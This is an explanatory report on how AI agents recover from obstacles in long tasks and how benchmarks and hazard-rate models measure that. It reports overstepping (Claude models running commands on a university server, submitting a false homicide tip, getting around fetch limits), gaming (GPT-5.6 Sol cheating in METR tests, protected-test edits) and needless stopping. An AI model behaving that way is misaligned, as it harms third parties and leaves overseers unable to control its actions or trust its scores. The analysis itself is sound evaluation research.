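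The 65% figure depends heavily on the mix of errors. GPT-5 agents showed 151 of these behaviours in 72 runs with a denied permission, but only 6 in 72 runs with a missing software package. It also depends on which model judges the runs. When a second model reviewed 150 of the flagged runs, it agreed that a meltdown had occurred in 82% of them. If all the disagreements were false alarms, the overall rate would be about 53%.

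Some of the labels are debatable too. After a denied permission, agents most often gave the user advice that the study labelled unsafe, a category that includes suggesting a specific command to open up the file. But an agent that stops and explains how the user could grant access may be doing what the user wants. The study also treats most changes to a protected file's permissions as unsafe, whereas Singh and colleagues count restoring write access as a valid recovery in their read-only example. Similar commands could therefore raise an agent's score in one study and lower it in the other.

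More reasoning did not reduce the rate of meltdowns, but in the AGNI experiments it helped GPT-5.4-mini recover from surprises. Although the studies used different models and tasks, together they suggest that longer reasoning helps agents get past obstacles more than it helps them judge whether they should.

The harness can make problematic behaviour more common. In a pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, 53 of 80 runs contained at least one medium- or high-severity behaviour. Half the runs used a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal, and these contained 52 such behaviours, compared with 39 in the ordinary runs.

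### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents have also overstepped limits outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- reaching data that required a token or a fee;
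- getting around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classifies most of the behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

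*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes one example. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis, and it ended up running its own commands on the university's server. Grading only the finished analysis would not have revealed this.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as it had been told to do. The tip gave the police made-up information about an unsolved murder. The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. No obstacle had blocked the agent, so this mistake was not an attempt at recovery. But it shows that instructions cannot list every limit, and that a test should count more than violations of written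 rules.

These are cases that Anthropic found, so they don't show how often Claude met a restriction and stopped. The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### How cheating changed a measurement of ability

Overstepping can also make it hard to tell what an agent can do. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. The estimate depended on how METR counted runs with cheating.

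| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. The adaptation gap would have the same problem if a surprise led an agent to cheat more often.

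In Zhang's experiment, the same model never edited the protected test in its 16 runs without further pressure, possibly because Zhang stated the limit explicitly and gave the agent a way to report the conflict. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. However, if the runs are independent, zero edits in 16 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

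### Scoring four outcomes separately

An agent that stopped at every surprise would rarely overstep, but it would be nearly useless for long tasks, where surprises are more likely. Simply limiting how long an agent can run has a similar drawback. Jha and colleagues found that runs with meltdowns tended to be longer, but their preliminary analysis suggests that cutting off long runs to prevent meltdowns would make agents much less useful.

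A test of recovery should therefore report four outcomes:

- **Valid recovery:** the agent completes the task without crossing a limit.
- **Justified stopping:** the agent stops and explains the problem when no legitimate route remains, which is also the only case in which ToolMaze accepts ending a task.
- **Needless stopping:** the agent stops although it still has a legitimate route.
- **Overstepping:** the agent crosses a limit, whether or not it completes the task.

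Runs that fail in other ways, such as by saving the wrong counts, belong in a separate category. Chen, Zhu and colleagues use a similar scheme for software repairs, recording whether a check released each repair and whether the repair was correct.

Suppose a tester runs three agents on 50 tasks with accidental obstacles and 50 with genuine limits that leave no legitimate way to finish. The forceful agent works around every obstacle and limit, the timid agent always stops, and the careful agent usually checks why it is blocked before acting.

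| Result | Forceful agent | Timid agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid recoveries | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Justified stops | 0 | 50 | 45 |
| Needless stops | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Oversteps that complete the task | 50 | 0 | 2 |
| Other failures | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Score if the grader checks only the final file | 100% | 0% | 42% |
| Score if recoveries and justified stops both count | 50% | 50% | 85% |

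Checking only the file gives the forceful agent the highest score. Also giving credit for justified stops puts the careful agent first, but the other two then tie, even though the forceful agent breaks every limit and the third agent never gets past an obstacle.

A fair test of this kind should use the same error message in both versions and let the agent find out which kind of obstacle it faces. For the locked folder, the tester could include the audit notice in one version and the log of the faulty setup script in the other. A simulated user could answer questions, so that an agent can ask, finish the task, and get credit for a valid recovery. The tester should also count the questions, because an agent that asks before every command saves its user little work.

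Which mistake is worse depends on the job. A company might accept many needless stops from an agent that handles payments, but very few from one that works in a disposable copy of a project.

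## What widely used evaluations of long tasks capture and miss

The best-known evaluations of long tasks mostly report how often an agent finishes. Their designers did not set out to test recovery, but unexpected things still happen during the runs, so the scores partly reflect how well agents deal with them. Five questions help to show how much a score reveals about recovery:

- Can the environment contradict ordinary assumptions?
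- Can it change during the run?
- Does the evaluator know where the surprise is?
- Is there an ordinary version for comparison?
- Does the score include the cost of recovery?

### How METR builds and times its tasks

Kwa and colleagues assembled METR's original suite of 170 tasks from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Time a human needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four filenames |
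| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Solve a research engineering problem in machine learning |

Skilled professionals spent a total of 2,529 hours attempting most of the tasks. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, or used an estimate where it had no reliable timing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 are eight hours or longer, but METR timed people on only five of those.

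The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its example of a really long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Such a task repeatedly tests whether an agent can diagnose problems, so a long time horizon is some evidence that the agent can get past obstacles.

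However, the human times also include time spent on obstacles. Suppose one task takes a person two hours of programming, and another takes an hour of programming and an hour working out why a tool malfunctions. An agent that programs well but diagnoses badly might pass the first and fail the second. METR's curve treats the two tasks as equally long because it uses only the human time and the agent's result. Survival models, which treat failure as a risk that accumulates over a task, can't distinguish the two tasks either if they are fitted to the same data.

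The human times also exclude failed attempts, and only 286 of 558 attempts in HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, explains that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if an unexpected obstacle stopped some of them, the task's recorded length is based only on the people who got past it.

METR also removes some surprises before they can affect the score. It first tries a new model on a small set of tasks, chooses a harness and makes adjustments to prevent what it calls "spurious failures". During the main test, it restarts runs if its infrastructure breaks and repairs faulty tasks. This is sensible, since server crashes have little to do with how well a model can program. In ordinary use, though, there may be nobody to restart the agent, so coping with unreliable tools probably matters more there than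 in METR's time horizon measurements.

### What happens on messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks that take humans at least a minute on 16 "messiness" factors, which describe ways that difficult real work differs from a tidy test. One factor is a dynamic environment. Two others, whether the agent can make an irreversible mistake and whether the situation is hard to reset, limit which recoveries are possible. For example, an agent that overwrites the only copy of the log files can't count the errors in them, even if it correctly diagnoses its mistake.

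"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" found that models did worse on messier tasks, after controlling for task length. It also reports that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for relevant information. But success rose over time at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

This might suggest that agents are improving at recovery about as fast as at everything else. The evidence is weak, because the messiness score adds together many factors, such as limited resources and novelty, and few of the tasks involve a changing environment. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the original paper's statement that its environments typically "do not significantly change unless directly acted upon by the agent". Very few tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake. Performance on the messier half could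 therefore improve even if agents had made no progress at handling changes during a run.

No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that this should have been the main result. But that figure doesn't control for task length, so the low success rate could be partly due to the messier tasks being longer. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier. The comparison that controls for length is better evidence that messiness itself matters.

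Witkin's other main objection is to the human completion times. There were only about three successful attempts per HCAST task, mostly by people from the professional networks of METR's staff, and hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. He argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark.

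*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results, treating human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The available data could not rule out that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

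Witkin's point about realism matters more for recovery. Better human timings would make the time horizon more accurate, but they would not show how an agent copes with changes the tasks don't include.

### METR's own limits and its November 2026 update

METR is open about how imprecise its time horizon estimates are. The original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models' vision is poor.

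Task suites can also be too small to cover rare problems. To measure the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. With less variety, the suite could leave out the kind of task that agents fail in actual use. It could also leave out rare surprises. If a certain kind of surprise affects 1% of real tasks, a random sample of 228 tasks has a 10% chance of containing no examples of it, and will contain about two on average, which is far too few to measure how well an agent recovers from it.

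METR published new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly improving at work that could speed up AI research, and that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models did less well on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

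In both tasks, the agent gets no error message when its work is poor, just as it gets none during a silent failure. But an agent can often detect a silent failure with another query or a second source, while it may have no quick way to check whether a research idea is good. The results are therefore a reason to test agents where feedback is scarce, but only weak evidence about how they handle faulty tools.

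### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Thinkingbox

Each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 has its own container (an isolated computer environment), tests and a human-written solution. The environment can contradict the agent's assumptions, for example when a program is missing or a command behaves oddly. In some tasks, such as restoring lost edits from Git, the obstacle is the task itself and the instructions mention it. But the benchmark doesn't label where an agent is likely to be surprised, and a successful run gets the same score whether the agent overcame three obstacles or met none.

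On the AGNI pairs made from these tasks, surprises lowered agents' scores by 16 points on average, a drop that the ordinary score alone would not have shown.

Thinkingbox (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *One Success Isn't Reliability*) repeats each of its 507 business tasks many times. The tasks include changing a hotel booking and refunding part of an order. The agent has to follow the company's policies and talk to a simulated user, who supplies some facts only when asked. A program then checks the company's databases for wrong, missing or extra changes, which catches an agent that completes the request but also alters another customer's record.

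Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs, but it solved only 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have solved only about 0.03% of tasks all 20 times. Most of its successes came from tasks it solved every time, and it succeeded in about 36% of attempts at the other tasks.

The small model Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% in all 20.

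These drops are evidence that agents are inconsistent, not that they have trouble adapting to change. Thinkingbox restores the same databases before each attempt, and only the agent can use the tools that alter them. The simulated user's wording can vary, but the rest of the starting environment stays the same. Some agents may have met a tool error on one attempt and avoided it on the next, and researchers could check the recorded runs to see how often that happened. But many failed runs ended normally after the agent made valid changes to the records, with no error to prompt a recovery.

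The tasks also require few actions, averaging between 4.4 and 8.8 depending on the type of business, so an agent has little earlier work to redo when something goes wrong.

### HandsOffBench and Vending-Bench

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) describes 32 everyday projects in a simulated world with 70 web applications. A project can take thousands of steps, and later subtasks depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. The best model completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more capable one, but no agent completed a whole project.

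The lack of completed projects is less informative than it sounds. At a subtask success rate of 38.5%, an agent would complete even a project of five independent subtasks less than 1% of the time. Comparing the same subtasks in two settings is more useful. Some agents attempted a set of subtasks both in isolation and within complete projects, under identical scoring criteria, and did substantially worse within the projects.

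This resembles a test with paired tasks, but the two versions differ in the surrounding project, not in a planned surprise. Suppose one subtask is to book a hotel within a budget that the agent calculated earlier. Within the project, the agent may fail because it got the budget wrong, forgot it, or found that the booking site rejected its dates. Only the last is an interface surprise. To separate these causes, a tester could save the project just before the hotel subtask, correct any earlier mistakes, and let the agent continue. If its success rate rose to the level it reached on the subtask alone, the earlier mistakes would explain why it did worse within the project.

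*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score depends on how much the business is worth at the end. A run can use more than 20 million tokens. Every model tested had some runs that went badly wrong, for example after the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and agents rarely recovered. Vending-Bench 2 adds late deliveries and suppliers that go out of business.

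Here slow recovery does lower the score. If a supplier closes and the agent takes two weeks to find another, the machine sells less and the business ends with less money. This is close to the lost performance that researchers measure in self-adaptive systems. But the final balance also depends on how well the agent sets prices and chooses products, so an agent that trades well but responds slowly to surprises can finish ahead of one that responds quickly but trades poorly. Running the same business with reliable suppliers would provide a baseline for measuring how much the disruptions reduced the balance.

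### What the scores leave out

The table compares the five evaluations.

| Evaluation | Can the environment contradict assumptions? | Can it change during the run? | Does the evaluator know where the surprise is? | Is there an ordinary version? | Is recovery cost scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suites | Yes, by accident or as part of a debugging task | Rarely, except through the agent's actions | Not in general | No | Only if the agent runs out of time or tokens |
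| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Yes | Mostly through the agent's actions | Only where the obstacle is the task | No, but AGNI built pairs from it | No |
| Thinkingbox | Yes, for example through tool errors | Only through the agent's actions and the user's replies | No | No | No |
| HandsOffBench | Yes | Yes, the simulated world is dynamic | No | Only subtasks outside their projects | No |
| Vending-Bench | Yes, for example through an unexpected delivery date | Yes | Partly, from the simulator's records | No | Yes, mixed with business skill |

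None of the widely used evaluations of long tasks tests agents on the same task with and without a known surprise, so the reason for a pass or failure is unclear. An agent that passes may have recovered from a surprise or never encountered one. When an agent fails after a surprise, it might have failed without one too.

Suppose a share q of runs meets a surprise. If an agent finishes a share c of ordinary runs and recovers from a share r of surprises, then its overall success rate is:

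success rate = c × (1 − q(1 − r))

With surprises in 40% of runs, two very different agents can get almost the same score.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary runs (c) | 95% | 72% |
| Share of surprises it recovers from (r) | 35% | 95% |
| Overall success rate | 70% | 71% |
| Success on runs with a surprise | 33% | 68% |

Agent B scores slightly higher on the ordinary leaderboard, but it would succeed twice as often as agent A in an environment where every run contains a surprise. If surprises were rare, agent A would be far ahead. These differences can't be worked out from the overall score, because it is a single number and the formula has three unknowns. Running more of the same tasks would make the score more precise, but the unknowns still couldn't be determined from it.

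### Why designers keep environments fixed

Designers have good reason to avoid unplanned changes, which can make comparisons unfair and results hard to repeat. METR generally gives people and agents the same instructions and tools. If a website changed between a person's attempt and an agent's, the time the person took would no longer apply to the agent's task. Li and colleagues isolate every attempt because leftover records from one run could help or hinder the next, making success rates across repeated runs unreliable.

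Tasks are also easier to grade in a fixed environment. If the correct answer is a hotel's current price and the price changes halfway through, the grader has to decide which price to accept. Keeping the consequences of mistakes mild saves money too. METR explains in its paper that few of its tasks punish single mistakes, partly because tasks that do would raise the expected cost of timing people. A person who made an irreversible error after six hours would have to be paid for a run that produced no usable time.

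These reasons still leave room for planned surprises. A test in which a folder becomes read-only at the agent's second attempt to save is as repeatable as one in which the folder is always writable. ToolMaze's faults work this way, since they affect whichever suitable tool the agent calls first. The grader can also stay the same, as long as the goal doesn't change.

### What a changed version would cost

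Testers can use an existing suite for the ordinary half of a set of paired tasks and build only the versions with surprises. How much work that takes depends on how specific the changes are. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* reuses 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks and gives agents more and more tools, skills and helper agents. A program makes these changes by fixed rules, without a language model. Some agents then did worse on tasks they had previously solved. But the old tools still work, so the benchmark mainly tests whether agents can cope with a larger set of options.

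Breaking an assumption that a particular solution depends on takes more work. Each changed task needs a new reference solution, proof that the old solution fails, several trial runs, and maintenance. When METR updated its own suite, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and revised another 53, generally because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or opportunities to cheat, and these tasks had no planned surprises.

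Timing people on the tasks could be the largest expense. According to Witkin, METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour for HCAST, plus bonuses. Suppose a tester changes 30 tasks that take four hours each and wants three successful human attempts at each one. If half the attempts succeed, as in METR's original study, the tester has to pay for about six attempts per task, or 720 hours of work. That would cost $36,000 to $72,000 before bonuses. Surprises would probably raise the cost further by making people slower and more likely to fail.

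Testers can measure the adaptation gap without human timings. Those timings would mainly help show whether the surprise made the task harder for everyone. A version of the task that discloses the surprise to the agent gives some of the same information and requires only more agent runs.

The money might be better spent on more tasks. If the gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, 30 pairs give an average accurate to about 14 points either way, with 95% confidence. With 120 pairs, the margin falls to about 7 points. Thirty pairs could therefore be enough to show that an agent loses a third of its successes to surprises, but not to reliably distinguish two agents whose gaps differ by 10 points.

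Results from tasks with added surprises should also be reported separately from the original score. METR's 2026 update raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, mainly because of different tasks and random variation between runs. If METR mixed surprises into its main suite, a change in the time horizon could come from the new tasks or from the agents, so readers could no longer compare it with earlier results.

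## What success rates on tasks of different lengths reveal about recovery

Several researchers have used success rates at many task lengths, rather than a single overall rate, to infer how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Some interpret a falling risk as a sign that the agent corrects its errors.

### An illustrative model

The following model is an illustration, not a description of any real agent. Suppose surprises that defeat the plan arrive at a rate of a per hour of task length, and the agent recovers from each with probability r. Fatal surprises then arrive at a rate of a(1 − r) per hour, and the chance of completing a task of t hours is:

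success rate = exp(−a(1 − r)t)

Setting this to one half gives the 50% time horizon:

50% time horizon = ln 2 / (a(1 − r))

With one surprise an hour and a 90% chance of recovery, the horizon is 6.9 hours. Raising the chance of recovery to 95% halves the chance of failing to recover, which doubles the horizon to 13.9 hours. But a 6.9-hour horizon doesn't show that an agent recovers 90% of the time.

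| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises per hour (a) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of recovering from each (r) | 90% | 80% |
| 50% time horizon | 6.9 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Horizon with one more surprise per hour | 3.5 hours | 2.3 hours |

The first two rows give the same value of a(1 − r), so the agents have the same success rate at every task length, and testing more lengths would not tell them apart. Adding surprises would. If H₁ is the original horizon and H₂ is the horizon with one more surprise per hour, then:

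r = 1 − ln 2 × (1/H₂ − 1/H₁)

This gives 90% for agent A and 80% for agent B. The calculation still works if the agents also fail at a steady rate for unrelated reasons, because those failures cancel out.

The model assumes that surprises arrive independently and at a steady rate, that r is the same for every surprise, and that an agent always fails the task if it doesn't recover. It also assumes that recovery takes no time, that nothing else causes failure, and that all tasks are alike. The debate about METR's data is mostly about whether the risk is steady and whether the tasks are alike.

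### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human task time doesn't depend on how far it has got. Its 50% time horizon would then work like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

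This rule fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. It predicts that the task length an agent completes 80% of the time is 32% of the length it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considers the difference from 32% to be within the margin of error.

A constant hazard is a sign that the balance between surprises and recoveries stays the same during a task, whether that balance is good or bad. Ord suggests that a constant hazard is indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but this doesn't follow, because agents A and B both have a constant hazard and still recover from most surprises.

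Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

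success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall level of risk and κ (kappa, unrelated to the measure of agreement between judges) sets how the risk changes during the task. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The table shows the effect of κ for agents with the same 50% horizon.

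| Task length | κ = 1 (constant hazard) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Hamilton interprets a low κ as error correction, meaning that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. More capable models had a lower overall risk of failure, but their κ was no closer to the human value. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the new analysis and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate, mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

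Hamilton is cautious about these results. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for seven others. The two curves nearly agree in the middle of the data but not at the ends. According to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

Even a real fall in the hazard need not come from better recovery. An agent may meet most of its surprises at the start, when it first opens the folders and calls the tools. In the illustrative model, this would mean that a falls during the task while r stays the same.

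### How a mixture of tasks can imitate falling risk

The hazard can also appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent always recovers from 90% of surprises, but half the tasks contain one surprise an hour and half contain ten an hour. The table compares the agent's average success rate with the rate the squaring rule predicts from the one-hour tasks.

| Task length | Squaring rule | Actual average |
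|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 40% | 48% |
| 4 hours | 16% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 3% | 22% |

At eight hours, almost all of the successes come from tasks with few surprises. The agent seems less likely to fail as it goes on only because it has run out of hard tasks that it can still pass. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a horizon curve with a fitted κ below 1 (falling hazard) can't rule out a constant hazard within each task. The proof assumes that every task has the same pattern of risk over time, scaled by its difficulty. Under this assumption, mixing tasks of different difficulty can lower the fitted κ but never raise it. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with any κ of 0.6 or more within the tasks, including 1 (constant hazard) and 2 (rising hazard). More data of the same kind would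 not distinguish these possibilities, because they can all produce exactly the same curve. In one simulation where the hazard was constant within each task, the fitted κ was 0.53, slightly below the values for real agents.

The hazard could still be falling, since the proof doesn't show that it is constant or rising, but the curve is no evidence of a falling hazard.

METR's tasks vary in ways that human time doesn't capture. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and let difficulty depend more flexibly on human time. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since all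 the models attempted the same tasks, the shape of the curve may be partly due to the tasks. This could also explain why κ changed so little as models improved.

### What repeated runs add

Zhao's remedy is to run the agent several times on each task and measure pass^2, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. For a given overall success rate, pass^2 is higher when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others than when it is equally likely to solve every task, so it shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty for the agent.

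It also shows how the hazard changes, given some assumptions. With a constant hazard, two runs of a four-hour task face as much risk in total as one run of an eight-hour task. In the example with two kinds of task, two four-hour runs both succeed 22% of the time, which is exactly the success rate for one run at eight hours. More generally, if κ now describes the pattern within each task:

chance that two runs of length t both succeed = chance that one run of length 2^(1/κ) × t succeeds

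When κ = 2, the hazard rises over time, and the matching single run is only 1.4 times as long because the later hours are riskier. When κ = 0.5, the hazard falls over time, and the matching run is four times as long.

Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, so this result, taken at face value, implies that the hazard rises during a task.

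The method needs a further assumption, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption: the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. Both of these explanations fit:

| | Prefix assumption true | Prefix assumption false |
|---|---|---|
| Get through the first hour of a two-hour task | 80% | 65% |
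| Of those, get through the second hour | 62.5% | 77% |
| Complete the two-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Risk during the two-hour task | Rises from 20% to 37.5% | Falls from 35% to 23% |

Grading only the final result doesn't show which explanation is right. Zhao proves that this is a general problem. If final results are compatible with the prefix assumption, no analysis of them can detect that the assumption is false, even with repeated runs. Final results can contradict the assumption in special cases, for example if agents do better on longer tasks. Testers need to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and preferably run the same task at two lengths.

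### Four experiments on the prefix assumption

Zhao did this in four experiments with tests fixed in advance. The model received a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it had to multiply its current number by the next entry in the first list and add the next entry in the second. The short version of each task was the first half of the long version. The prompt came from *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026), which argues that models fail at such repetitive work when small internal errors add up and cross a threshold.

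Each experiment used 100 new tasks, with eight runs at each length. The last column shows how much less often the model got the shared steps right when they were part of the longer task.

| Experiment | Model | Shared steps | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-8B | First 24 of 48 | 15.5 points |
| Second, at two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24 of 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
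| Third | Qwen3-8B | First 24 of 48 | 9.5 points |
| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | First 48 of 96 | 31.5 points |

The prefix assumption was therefore false every time. In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but 573 did when it continued to step 48. In part of the second experiment, among runs that reached step 19, the model failed during steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued.

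In the third experiment, most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, which accounted for 11.5 points. Asking for more answers accounted for 1.3 points, and an extra instruction in some of the prompts offset 3.3. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the drop, and asking for more answers also had a clear effect. Some of its long runs ended without a readable answer, but the drop would still be at least 22.8 points if all of those runs had been correct on the shared steps.

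The experiments also directly measured the risk of error within the long runs. If the risk at each step doesn't rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right should be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points below that square. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task with the correct starting number, the error rate returned to about the level of a short task. An agent could restart a long task partway through in the same way, but only if it can check the intermediate result.

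These experiments cover one artificial task and two small models, without tools or unexpected events. Some evidence suggests that agents have the same problem, including the lower scores on subtasks within HandsOffBench's projects. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites research on web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history of interactions. It seems risky to assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task.

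### METR's data analysed again

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to two releases of METR's data. Runs launched together might fail for a shared reason, such as a server problem, which would make the hazard seem to rise, so one version of the analysis compares only runs from different batches. The table shows how many models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes had a 95% confidence interval that included only rising hazards.

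| Analysis | Original data | 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

None of the main analyses, for these or weaker models, gave an interval that lay entirely in the range of a falling hazard. The evidence for a rising hazard is less consistent. In the 2026 data, it disappears when the analysis excludes tasks whose human completion times are estimates, which include most of METR's longest tasks.

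All of this depends on the prefix assumption. If longer tasks are harder from the first step, the method will show a rising hazard even when there is none. METR's data therefore don't support the idea that agents get safer as they go on, and they aren't good evidence that agents get less safe. The data also don't show whether people have a lower κ because they recover better.

### Errors that breed errors

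Experiments that control what happens during a run give better evidence about why risk changes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Still, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, made its first mistake within 15 turns in half of its runs.

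A model that has a constant chance p of getting each step right and can't correct mistakes will complete ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time. That is 69 steps if p is 99% and 138 if p is 99.5%. A model that made mistakes on 1% of steps but corrected half of them would also reach 138. These figures assume constant accuracy, but accuracy declined over the run.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, even if the total was already wrong. Large models that answered without reasoning first, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after an error-free history and got worse as the share of errors increased. Past mistakes therefore made new ones more likely, and increasing a model's size did not prevent this.

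Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they didn't refer back to those answers. Hiding older turns also helped the models that didn't reason. Most current agents reason, so earlier errors probably affect them less. The effect of earlier errors also can't fully explain Zhao's results, since both models in those experiments reasoned and still did worse on longer tasks.

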